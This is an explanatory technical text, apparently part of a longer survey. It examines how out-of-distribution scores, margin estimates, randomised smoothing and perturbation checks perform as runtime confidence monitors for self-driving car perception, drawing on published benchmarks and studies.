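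### Scores from distances

The layer before the logits holds more information, often hundreds of numbers per crop, called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a crop's features lie from the centre of each class:

squared distance to class c = (f − μ) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)ᵀ

Here f is the crop's list of features, μ is the average list for class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance, a table of how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The score is the negative of the smallest squared distance to any class. The covariance makes the distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 within each class. A crop one unit from the class average in the first feature is half a standard deviation away, which is ordinary, while the same difference in the second feature is ten standard deviations.

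The method treats each class as a single cloud of points. If "vehicle" consisted of two clusters, say cars and buses, the average would lie between them, where there might be no vehicles. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this assumption by measuring the distance to the k-th closest training example, but they need more memory and time. With a million stored crops of 512 features each, the car would need about 2 GB of memory and roughly half a billion multiplications per new crop, unless the developer kept only some of the examples or used a faster search.

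A variant that needs less computation measures distance between softmax shares. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) average the shares over all correct predictions for a class, then reject any output that lies further from that average than the nearest wrong prediction does. This rule is deliberately strict, but a single wrong prediction with a share close to 100% would shrink the accepted zone to almost nothing, and such predictions are the main problem with softmax. Sikar and colleagues tested the method only on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

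### Results on standard benchmarks

OpenOOD divides its unfamiliar images into near and far collections. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near images show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far images include digits and textures. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and combinations on ImageNet and found that no method was best on every collection. In a harder version of the test, blurred or restyled images of known classes count as familiar, and the detector has to accept them while rejecting new classes. All current approaches struggled with that version, which is closer to driving because a car in drizzle should keep recognising pedestrians and flag only what it can't recognise.

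A score's performance also depends on the network's training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 scores on 56 ImageNet networks that shared the ResNet-50 design but differed in training. The interaction between score and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar image explained more, at 34%.

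Several of the top-ranked scores did best, or nearly so, on the network trained with the original recipe, which their inventors had probably used to develop them. Newer recipes improve accuracy by changing the features, and these scores depend on the old patterns. Among networks more accurate than the original (76%), detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy improved, though the correlation was very weak. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), also reports that detectors perform differently at different stages of training. A developer who retrains the network should therefore retest the score rather than just keep the old threshold.

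Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well each score detects ordinary errors. The table includes GRAM, which checks for unusual statistics in both the early and late layers of the network.

| AUROC, average over 56 networks | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images: right against wrong labels | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Rightly labelled familiar images against unfamiliar ones | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
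| Wrongly labelled familiar images against unfamiliar ones | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

GRAM distinguishes novel images from familiar ones about equally well whether or not the network labelled the familiar ones correctly, but it is no better than chance at finding ordinary errors. Softmax is good at finding errors but often confuses them with novel images. That confusion matters little to a developer who wants to catch errors, since the car should reject both. A developer who replaced softmax with GRAM would gain a novelty detector but lose the ability to find most of the 200 errors in the running example.

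### Evidence from road images

Road scenes contain many things that the usual training classes leave out. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) lists road works, water and animals as examples. A single out-of-distribution score for the whole image is of limited use in these scenes, because an unknown object typically fills a small part of a familiar street. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) proposes scoring each pixel instead and treating groups of flagged pixels as unknown objects.

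Researchers now compare such methods on dedicated benchmarks. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) is a benchmark for anomaly segmentation, the task of marking the pixels that belong to unusual objects. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of such methods, draws on it and on an older benchmark, Fishyscapes. These benchmarks are useful for ranking methods, but a method that scores well on pixels can still make a poor alarm. Suppose an obstacle covers 400 of an image's 2 million pixels, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It marks 380 pixels of the obstacle and about 100,000 pixels of ordinary street. The software would have to discard nearly all of the false pixels by looking for compact groups, but false pixels can easily form compact groups too.

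In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested a distance score against a stated safety requirement. They used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German and Swiss street scenes. For each of 19 classes, they calculated the mean and covariance of the network's outputs over up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. They then rejected pixels whose Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class was too large.

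The example requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least 50% of pixels accepted. Risk is one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions, so both false and missing pixels increase it. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| Test images | Overlap before rejection | AUROC of the distance | Pixels accepted at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
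| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.01–0.2% |

All three networks met the requirement in new Cityscapes cities and two met it in Karlsruhe, but they all failed elsewhere. On the American and Israeli images, the distance score reduced the risk to 15% only when it rejected more than 99% of the pixels. With half the pixels accepted, the best network had a risk of about 29%. For one network, a stricter threshold increased the risk on several collections because it rejected a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones.

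The distance therefore worked well where the network worked well, but lost most of its value where a warning mattered most. Unfamiliar streets don't explain all of the decline. Some BDD100K cameras don't face forward, and A2D2 splits some classes more finely, so a reasonable label can count as an error. The results are also optimistic because the researchers varied the threshold separately within each image's range of distances, which they say isn't feasible online. A car would need one threshold fixed in advance.

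They measured the distance on the network's outputs rather than its features, which hold more information. Feature distances might have done better, but there are reasons to doubt they would solve the problem.

### Unusual features, undecided labels and novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula cannot fix these scores. Feature distances measure whether the network's internal values are unusual, and logit scores measure how uncertain the network is between the classes it was trained on. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source, and training a network only to separate known classes does not require it to learn features that reveal this.

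Li and colleagues' simplest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled 95% of familiar images correctly. Fur and ears would be enough to tell a cat from a truck, and when the network was shown dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The illustrative road network has only four classes and could have the same weakness. If an upright shape is enough to separate pedestrians from vehicles, a fallen sign leaning against a wall might have the same features as a pedestrian.

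Networks with more classes learn more features, so Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet networks. For each, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar features. It used labelled examples of both, which would not be available to a real detector. On the hardest collection, new classes from the larger ImageNet archive, even the oracle could not fully separate them. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible because a distance can't separate images whose features coincide.

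The Mahalanobis distance also makes errors because it uses every feature, while only a few help detect any particular kind of novelty. When the researchers used knowledge of the unfamiliar images to keep only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the combinations that helped with one collection of images made detection worse on others, so a developer can't make this selection without knowing what the car will encounter.

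Logit scores can be low for familiar images and high for new ones. Ambiguous images, such as ImageNet photographs with several objects, get low scores even when the network trained on many like them. Logit scores separated these from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled clear pictures of dogs "truck" as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

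Li and colleagues measured the FPR95 of four logit scores on 14 ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar collections. On average, the softmax score missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, and the largest logit, the entropy of the shares and the energy each missed over 60%. The largest network did better than most, but it still missed 45% to 56% on the hardest collection, depending on the score.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

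An ensemble's uncertainty score measures how much its members disagree about which class is right. With more training data from the known classes, the members agree more, and they may also come to agree about objects none of them has seen. Li and colleagues illustrated this by estimating the uncertainty in the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and the detection of unfamiliar images got worse. They approximated the uncertainty mathematically instead of training separate networks, so the experiment supports the argument but does not measure how fast a real ensemble would deteriorate. It also does not contradict Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles cope relatively well with damaged images of known classes.

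Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to training and rewards an even split between the classes on them:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar images + α × cross-entropy against an even split on outliers

The constant α sets the weight of the outliers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, training with outliers improved detection on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers used. It also made the network less accurate on altered images and on new sources of familiar classes, by more than 10% across the collections tested. That would be a poor tradeoff for a car, which encounters pedestrians in odd light far more often than objects from no known class.

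Adding an explicit class for "anything else", such as the "background" class in the running example, has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

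Generative models seem more promising, because they learn how probable each image is under the training data, written p(x). But a low probability isn't the same as a high chance of novelty, which also depends on how probable the image is under the unfamiliar source:

chance that x is novel, relative to familiar ∝ p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be novel. Its AUROC as a novelty score is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero reaches about 0.92, because it ranks larger numbers as more novel. Real models showed the same conflict between modelling familiar data well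 and detecting novel data. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, failed badly at detecting photographs of textures even though it had trained only on ImageNet, while its results on plants and animals were decent.

Irreducible error falls slowly as networks get larger. The largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on the hardest dataset. Li and colleagues also found a large additional gap between each network's best ordinary score and the oracle, at every network size.

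"Irreducible" is a strong word for this evidence. The oracle is a linear classifier that uses only the next-to-last layer, and a more flexible classifier, or one that also uses earlier layers, might find differences it misses. GRAM's results suggest this, because GRAM detects novel inputs but not wrong labels, which a score that measured only doubt about the label couldn't do. The three-class example also exaggerates the problem, which shrinks with more classes. Still, Pearce and colleagues had independently attributed most of the softmax score's failures to overlapping features, and a neural network for road vehicles has far fewer classes than ImageNet.

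### Responses and a theoretical limit

A later study supports the measurements but identifies a separate fault in some benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a document classifier on which the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.555. Memos, the class meant to be novel, had been in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. Retraining the classifier without memos raised the AUROC to 0.937. Poor results can therefore come from a badly built test, and a developer should check that "unknown" road objects were absent from the training data.

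Correcting this fault did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier given labelled examples of the new class separated it with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched this classifier. Balachandran presents the work as a complement to theirs, not a rebuttal. It is a preprint by a single researcher, mostly on documents, text and small images, so it provides little evidence of how large the gap would be on a road.

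In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied learning methods that see only familiar data. They proved that when familiar and novel inputs overlap, under fairly general conditions, no such method can approach the best possible detector for every kind of novelty it might face.

The bell curves give an intuition for the proof. If familiar and novel numbers are equally common, the best rule flags everything above 1 when the novel numbers are centred on 2, and everything below −1 when they are centred on −2. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no amount of familiar data can show which rule to use, and any compromise is worse than the best rule in at least one case.

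Fang and colleagues also proved that out-of-distribution detection can be learned in some restricted situations, for example where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and the method can represent a rich enough set of rules. They note that the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in some practical settings. This gives developers a reason to narrow the problem. No score can be guaranteed to detect every unknown object, but one designed and tested for loose cargo, animals and fallen trees might detect those.

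### Why most alarms would be false

Rarity is a problem even for a fairly good detector. Suppose one crop in 10,000 shows something novel, which is an invented rate. At the 95% threshold, the monitor flags 5% of ordinary crops, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest it would catch at most about 40% of novel ones. Then

share of alarms that are right = n × c / (n × c + (1 − n) × f)

where n is the share of crops that are novel, c is the share of novel crops caught, and f is the share of ordinary crops flagged. With these numbers the result is 0.00004 / (0.00004 + 0.05), or about one alarm in 1,250. In an hour, the illustrative network would raise about 1,800 alarms on ordinary crops and one or two on novel ones.

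Catching more novel objects barely raises the share of alarms that are right. Even if the detector caught all of them, only one alarm in 500 would be right. To raise that share much further, the detector has to flag a smaller share of ordinary crops. For half the alarms to be right with 40% of novel crops caught, it could flag only one ordinary crop in 25,000. Lowering the threshold would bring the rate for ordinary crops down to that level, but the detector would then catch far fewer than 40% of the novel crops.

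This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their images are unfamiliar. OpenOOD tests ImageNet networks on 45,000 familiar images, and one of its "near" collections has 49,000 unfamiliar ones. With that mixture, nine out of ten of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The true share of unfamiliar images on the road is unknown, and Krumpl and colleagues acknowledge that this is so for any system in use. If the share were one in 1,000, about one alarm in 126 would be correct, which is still too few for emergency braking.

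The car could wait for several flagged crops in a row before reacting, but this would remove only isolated false alarms. A pedestrian carrying a ladder is harmless but may be flagged for as long as they stay in view.

An alarm on an ordinary crop is still useful if the crop's label is wrong. How often that happens depends on the score. GRAM did no better than chance at separating right labels from wrong ones, so with the network's 2% error rate, only about 36 of the 1,800 hourly alarms would fall on errors. The softmax score would catch more errors.

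### Where the scores still help

Out-of-distribution scores are more useful when the system can combine many images before it reacts. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of crops on ordinary roads and 15% in thick fog. A single flag is very weak evidence of fog. Over 100 separate scenes, though, the monitor would typically flag between 3 and 7 on an ordinary road and between 11 and 19 in fog. The car could respond to that difference by slowing down or by recognising that it has left its operational design domain. This would take minutes rather than tenths of a second, which is fast enough for a change in the weather but too slow for a sudden obstacle such as a deer.

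The same approach suits sensor faults, which usually persist. Henriksson distinguishes a scratched lens, which makes familiar scenes look abnormal, from a new kind of driving scene. Either might shift the scores of many consecutive images. Krumpl and colleagues included artificial images designed to imitate failures such as sensor faults, and found that results varied more between scores and networks on these images than on near collections. The developer therefore has to test the chosen score on recordings from dirty, misaligned and partly blocked cameras. Simple checks on brightness or sharpness may detect some of these faults with much less computation.

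False alarms also matter less when nobody has to act on them immediately. A test fleet records far more images than people can label, and the developer wants to label the unusual ones. In the example above, one in 1,250 flagged crops is novel, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so labelling flagged crops finds novel objects eight times as fast as labelling crops at random. Labelling only the crops with the most extreme scores might find them faster still. Selecting by score would still miss objects that the network confidently mistakes for known ones, so a sensible developer would also label some crops at random.

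Henriksson and colleagues describe how developers could use such findings. The developer identifies the conditions in which the system performs badly, collects more data for them, and retrains the network or adds another safety measure. If neither is enough, the developer excludes those conditions from the operational design domain. Under this process, the three Cityscapes networks would need new training data before being used in the United States, and the failed requirement would have shown this before release. Discovering this requires labelled American images, though, so the developer has to do it in advance and can't leave it to the monitor in the car.

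## Using sensitivity to perturbation

A sensitivity measure shows how easily the network's classification of an image crop changes when the crop changes slightly, whereas an out-of-distribution score shows how the crop differs from the training data. If the network classifies a crop as "pedestrian" but switches to "background" after a change too small for a person to see, there is little reason for the planner to rely on either classification.

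An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network's answer changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an attacker can usually find such an alteration for an image the network classifies correctly. The margin of an input is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the answer. A developer can use the margin as a confidence score even if an attack is unlikely, because it measures how close the input is to getting a different label.

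### Estimating the margin

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the margin, which is a distance between images, from the gap between two logits, which is a difference between outputs. The gap can be large even when the margin is small, if the gap shrinks quickly as the image changes. The gradient of the gap gives its rate of change with respect to each pixel value, and the gradient's norm, or length, is the rate of change in the steepest direction.

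In the worst direction, a small change of size r lowers the gap by about r times the norm. The label changes when the gap reaches zero, so

estimated margin = logit gap / norm of the gap's gradient

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses this first-order estimate, which assumes that the gap keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose two crops both have the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0, so the gap between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" is 4 and the softmax score is 97.3%. If the gradient has a norm of 20 for one crop and 2 for the other, the margins are 0.2 and 2.0.

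These distances assume pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour crop of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so a change of 0.2 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half a brightness step, where the camera's full range is 255 steps. A change of 2.0 alters each by four to five steps. Both would be hard to see, but the first is smaller than the rounding in an ordinary image file.

The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the nearest alternative. If the gap of 6 between "pedestrian" and "background" had a gradient norm of 60, the estimated margin would be only 0.1. The developer therefore has to estimate the margin for every other class and keep the smallest.

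Temperature scaling doesn't change this margin, because dividing all the logits by the same number divides the gap and its gradient equally. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) recommends scores based on margins in the network's last layer for a similar reason. Rescaling all the logits together doesn't change how these scores rank the outputs, but it can change how softmax scores rank them.

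Margins in the last layer are easier to calculate but closer to what softmax already measures. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) calculated limits on the softmax score for one vision transformer, in which the average distance to the boundaries between classes was 5. Any input at least 5.07 from the boundaries must have a softmax score of at least 90%, and any input within 0.42 of a boundary can't score above 60%. A margin in the image also depends on all the earlier layers, so it can differ more from the softmax score.

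The first-order estimate can be badly wrong. In a ReLU network, it is exact as long as the change stays within one region where the network is linear, but a modern network has a huge number of these regions, and the gradient can be quite different in the next one. *The Missing Margin* (2023) instead searches for the nearest boundary point for each alternative class and keeps the closest. It accepts a point if the outputs for the two classes differ by no more than 0.001. The search is more precise but runs the network many times for each image.

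### Agreement among altered copies

A simpler check needs no gradient. The developer makes copies of the crop with small random changes, runs the network on each, and calculates

agreement = copies that keep the original label / all copies

Random changes are much less likely to affect the label than the worst possible change of the same size. Suppose the boundary near a crop is flat and the noise on each of the 12,288 values has a standard deviation of 0.1. The total change then has a size of about 11, which is 55 times a margin of 0.2, yet only 2.3% of the noisy copies would change label because almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. With a margin of 2.0, practically no copy would change label. Twenty copies would often fail to distinguish the two crops, since all 20 would keep the original label 63% of the time even with the smaller margin.

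Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, try to solve this problem by changing the pixels that matter most. An attribution estimates how much each pixel value contributed to the network's answer. One way to calculate it is to brighten the picture gradually from black to the actual image and add up the effect of each value along the way. For a value x with attribution A, the ratio A/x approximates how sensitive the output is to that value. The method then sets values to black at random, with

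chance of choosing value j = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / sum of |Aₖ / xₖ| over all values

A value of 0.8 with an attribution of 0.4 has an attribution-to-value ratio of 0.5. A value of 0.1 with an attribution of 0.1 has a ratio of 1, so the method is twice as likely to choose it, although it contributed less to the answer. The confidence score is the share of altered copies that keep the original label.

The method suits attacks that rely on a small part of the image. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a printed patch made a network label a sailing boat "banana". Hiding the pixels with the highest attributions often changed the label back to the type of boat. The poster *Self Improving Cyber Physical System Attribution Based Confidence ABC for Deep Learning* reports that hiding the top 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with such patches.

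The results are less encouraging for everyday use. In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, a confidence threshold of 0.85 would have rejected 30% of ordinary digits and accepted 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of pictures of letters. If the car in the running example rejected 30% of its crops, it would reject almost 11,000 an hour. Jha and colleagues tested the method on digits and ImageNet photographs, not on driving data.

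The method doesn't need training data or a held-out set for calibration, which helps a car maker that buys a finished network from a supplier. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also claims that its scores correspond to probabilities and that retraining the network requires no new calibration. But the score is the probability that an altered copy keeps its label, not that the label is right. If it were the probability that the label is right, the 30% of digits that score below 0.85 would each have at least a 15% chance of being wrong, so the network would misread at least 4.5% of all digits. Networks usually misread far fewer. The paper also says that a vehicle would probably need a separate monitor for its surroundings.

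### Vetting single outputs for aircraft

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes using randomly changed copies of an input to approve or flag individual outputs in aircraft. The monitor makes 1,000 copies, changing every value by a random amount up to a limit ε, and counts how many the network gives the original label. If the count exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the output. Otherwise, it passes the case on, for example to a human expert.

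The developer calibrates the limit and threshold on correctly labelled images and attacked versions of them. For each class, the developer tries every combination and keeps the one with the highest weighted average of the share of genuine images accepted and the share of attacked images flagged. Katz and colleagues gave the second share a weight of 0.7 because they consider missing an attack worse than rejecting a genuine image.

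They tested DEM on two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared it with LID, an earlier detector that uses values inside the network. The table shows four of the ten classes for one of the networks.

| Class | Genuine accepted, DEM | Genuine accepted, LID | Attacked flagged, DEM | Attacked flagged, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 76% | 99% | 54% |
| Ship | 88% | 79% | 96% | 57% |
| Automobile | 65% | 80% | 94% | 43% |
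| Cat | 51% | 74% | 91% | 52% |

Across all classes and both networks, DEM flagged 86% to 99% of attacked images and accepted 50% to 99% of genuine ones. On the network in the table, it rejected about 27% of genuine images on average, which would mean about 9,500 false alarms an hour in the running example. A second version of DEM uses two thresholds to sort outputs into genuine, attacked and unknown, so the expert has to examine only the unknown ones. It still recognised only 41% of genuine cats on the same network.

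Katz and colleagues say that the results as a whole don't meet aerospace standards, but suggest that the best classes do. Their evidence for the best classes is weak. They cite a guideline that an extremely improbable failure should occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. The test for frogs, the best class, had 452 attacked images. Even if DEM had caught all of them, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 0.7%.

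The choice of test images is a bigger problem for a confidence score. Before calibration, the researchers removed every image that the network misclassified without an attack. The test therefore measures how well DEM separates attacked images from ones the network classified correctly, but not whether it would catch any of the 200 ordinary errors in the running example. They also used the same type of attack for calibration and testing. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work against known attacks.

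### Coverage checks

Neuron coverage comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. For a neural network, the simplest version is

coverage of a test set = units activated by at least one test image / all units

Coverage here is the share of the network's units that the tests activate, which is different from the coverage on a risk-coverage curve. If the tests activate 900 of 1,000 units, the developer can look for images that activate the other 100, often by altering existing ones. But the calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so a test set can reach full coverage even if the network gets every image wrong.

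A runtime monitor can use the same idea by recording the range of values that each unit takes on the training data, then flagging a crop that produces values outside those ranges. Outside-the-Box, which caught the largest share of errors in Guérin and colleagues' comparison, uses such ranges for each class. The check is fast because it needs only one run of the network. But it doesn't measure the margin, so a crop can lie well within every range and still be close to a boundary between two classes.

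The monitor can also raise false alarms by chance. If a layer has 512 units and each leaves its range on one ordinary crop in 1,000, independently of the others, at least one unit will do so on 40% of ordinary crops. To reduce these false alarms, the developer has to widen the ranges or require several units to leave their ranges at once, and either change makes the monitor less likely to flag a real problem.

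### A margin with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing turns agreement among noisy copies into a proven minimum margin. Cohen and colleagues replace the original classifier with a smoothed one, whose answer is the label that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, then no change smaller than the following radius can alter the smoothed answer:

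certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here, a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so noise of 0.25 gives a certified radius of 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. This radius covers a change of almost five brightness steps in each of 1,000 pixel values.

The proof considers the worst classifier that gives 99% of the noisy copies the same label. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the change in the image. When the image moves a distance r towards this boundary, the noisy copies move with it, and the share that keeps the label falls to Φ(2.326 − r/0.25). This share reaches one half at r = 0.58, where another label could become the most common. Any other classifier with the same 99% keeps the label for at least as large a share, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's design.

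The price is accuracy, because the network has to recognise objects through the noise. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Radius | Right label, guaranteed within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. These figures date from 2019, when smoothing was the only method that could give such a guarantee on full-size ImageNet images. They therefore show the trade-off rather than today's best results.

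Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so the share p has to be replaced by a lower bound estimated from a sample. Establishing a bound of 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 copies, even if they all get the same label. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car that used the original network's label with the smoothed classifier's radius would have no guarantee.

### Small margins and overconfidence

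A margin is more useful as a confidence score if softmax is also unreliable on inputs with small margins. Qin, Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They attacked every test image, measured how large a change was needed to alter its label, and divided the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. They then compared the average softmax score with the accuracy in each group.

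Accuracy rose with the margin on all three collections, so small margins help to identify ordinary errors. The softmax score also rose, but it was higher than the accuracy in every group. This gap was generally largest for images with small margins and close to zero for those with large ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its group with the smallest margins was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting, but didn't test this. Networks trained separately on the same data also gave less consistent probabilities for images with small margins.

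The experiment shows that the size of the overconfidence depends on the margin, and a single temperature can't correct for that. It's unclear whether the margin is better than softmax at finding errors, because Qin and colleagues didn't compare the two on a risk-coverage curve. Both rise with accuracy, so they partly contain the same information.

Qin and colleagues used this finding to change the training instead of adding a check during operation. Label smoothing trains a network towards a target slightly below 100% for the correct class. With four classes, for example, the target might be 92.5% for the correct class and 2.5% for each of the others. They set a separate target for each margin group. If the network's confidence on held-out images exceeded its accuracy in a group, they lowered the target for training images in that group. This adds no computation when the car runs the network.

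| ECE on CIFAR-100 | Ordinary images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| Label smoothing, one target | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Label smoothing, target set by margin | 2.3% | 13.2% |

The method's calibration error was little more than half that of temperature scaling on ordinary images, but only slightly lower on damaged ones. An average gap of 13 points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead a planner.

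### Stable wrong answers

A label with a large margin is stable but may still be wrong. If the network has learned to label every tall, narrow shape "pedestrian", a lamppost can keep that label through every small change to the image, and randomised smoothing would certify the wrong label.

Unfamiliar inputs can have especially large margins. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) calls it "fundamentally flawed" to use distance from a boundary as confidence, because points with large values tend to be far from any given boundary, regardless of the training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem on distant inputs leads to the same conclusion, because the logit gap keeps growing while its gradient stays the same, so the margin grows too.

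The guarantee of a 90% score applied to any input far enough from the boundaries, including one nowhere near the training data. A feature space can have a lot of room for such inputs. For the vision transformer in "An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning", it measured 110 units across, while the region around the training data measured about 10. The 2017 work proposes measuring the distance to examples of each class instead of the distance to the boundaries, but this is an out-of-distribution score and has the same problems as the others.

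A small margin is therefore a better reason to reject an output than a large margin is to accept one.

### Fog, low sun and hidden signs

The margin is also of little use for judging the changes a car is most likely to meet. Light haze that raised every value in the 64 by 64 crop by 0.2 would be a change of about 22, or 38 times the certified radius of 0.58. The haze might leave the label unchanged, because it doesn't change the image in the worst direction, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than 0.58. A van that hides half a pedestrian changes the image even more in places. The developer has to test such conditions directly.

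In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST ran five object detectors on the same images of a stop sign: two versions of YOLO, two of DETR, and RT-DETR. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the five scores for the sign, so it shows disagreement between detectors rather than the response to small pixel changes. They set any score below 0.20 to zero.

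The main tests used a driving simulator. The car approached the sign at 30 mph, and the researchers wanted the average score to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of it, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the height and direction of the sun, each at three levels, and combined every setting with four degrees of obstruction to make 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

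In many scenarios the detectors worked well, with their average score rising and their disagreement shrinking as the car approached the sign. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. Obstruction could be just as serious in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, the average score was almost zero at the stopping distance and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres away. The detectors disagreed strongly over part of the approach, which could have served as a warning.

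In other cases the detectors agreed on the wrong answer. With an altered sign in clear weather, their average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car got closer, while their disagreement shrank. The same thing happened in a real car at 25 mph, with a person partly blocking the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five detectors scored the sign near zero. In a second real run, at 10 mph, the average dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered, but this time the disagreement rose sharply.

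Vassilev and colleagues take a low average score with little disagreement to mean that all the detectors have failed. That works in a test, where the researchers know that a road sign is present. In traffic, five scores of zero could equally mean that there is no sign. Altering the image slightly wouldn't resolve this, because a missed object has no bounding box whose stability the car could check.

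Their results are more useful for deciding where a system may drive. If the detectors often fail in dense fog, a developer could exclude it from the operational design domain or require another sensor in those conditions. The study covers only stop signs, though, and its simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. The real runs broadly resembled the simulated ones but were too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

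### The cost of checking in a moving car

The estimated margin takes the least computation of the perturbation measures. With four classes it needs three gradients, while ODIN needs one, and each gradient takes at least about as much computation as another run of the network. For each object it classifies, the example car would go from 10 runs a second to the equivalent of at least 40.

Methods based on copies need far more runs: about 3,000 a second per object for the 299 copies in a smoothing certificate, and 10,000 for DEM's 1,000 copies. A graphics processor can handle many copies at once, but a street scene also contains many objects. Katz and colleagues report an analysis time of under 0.003 seconds per sample on a laptop. If this covers all 1,000 copies, the check fits easily between two decisions. If it covers only one, running the copies one after another could take up to three seconds.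 Their images were also only 32 by 32 pixels.

The car could run the check only on the outputs that matter most, such as a "background" label on something directly ahead. Checking one crop in 100 would cut DEM's average load from 10,000 runs a second to 100. The computer would still need enough spare capacity to process all 1,000 copies within a tenth of a second for each check, and several urgent crops might arrive together.

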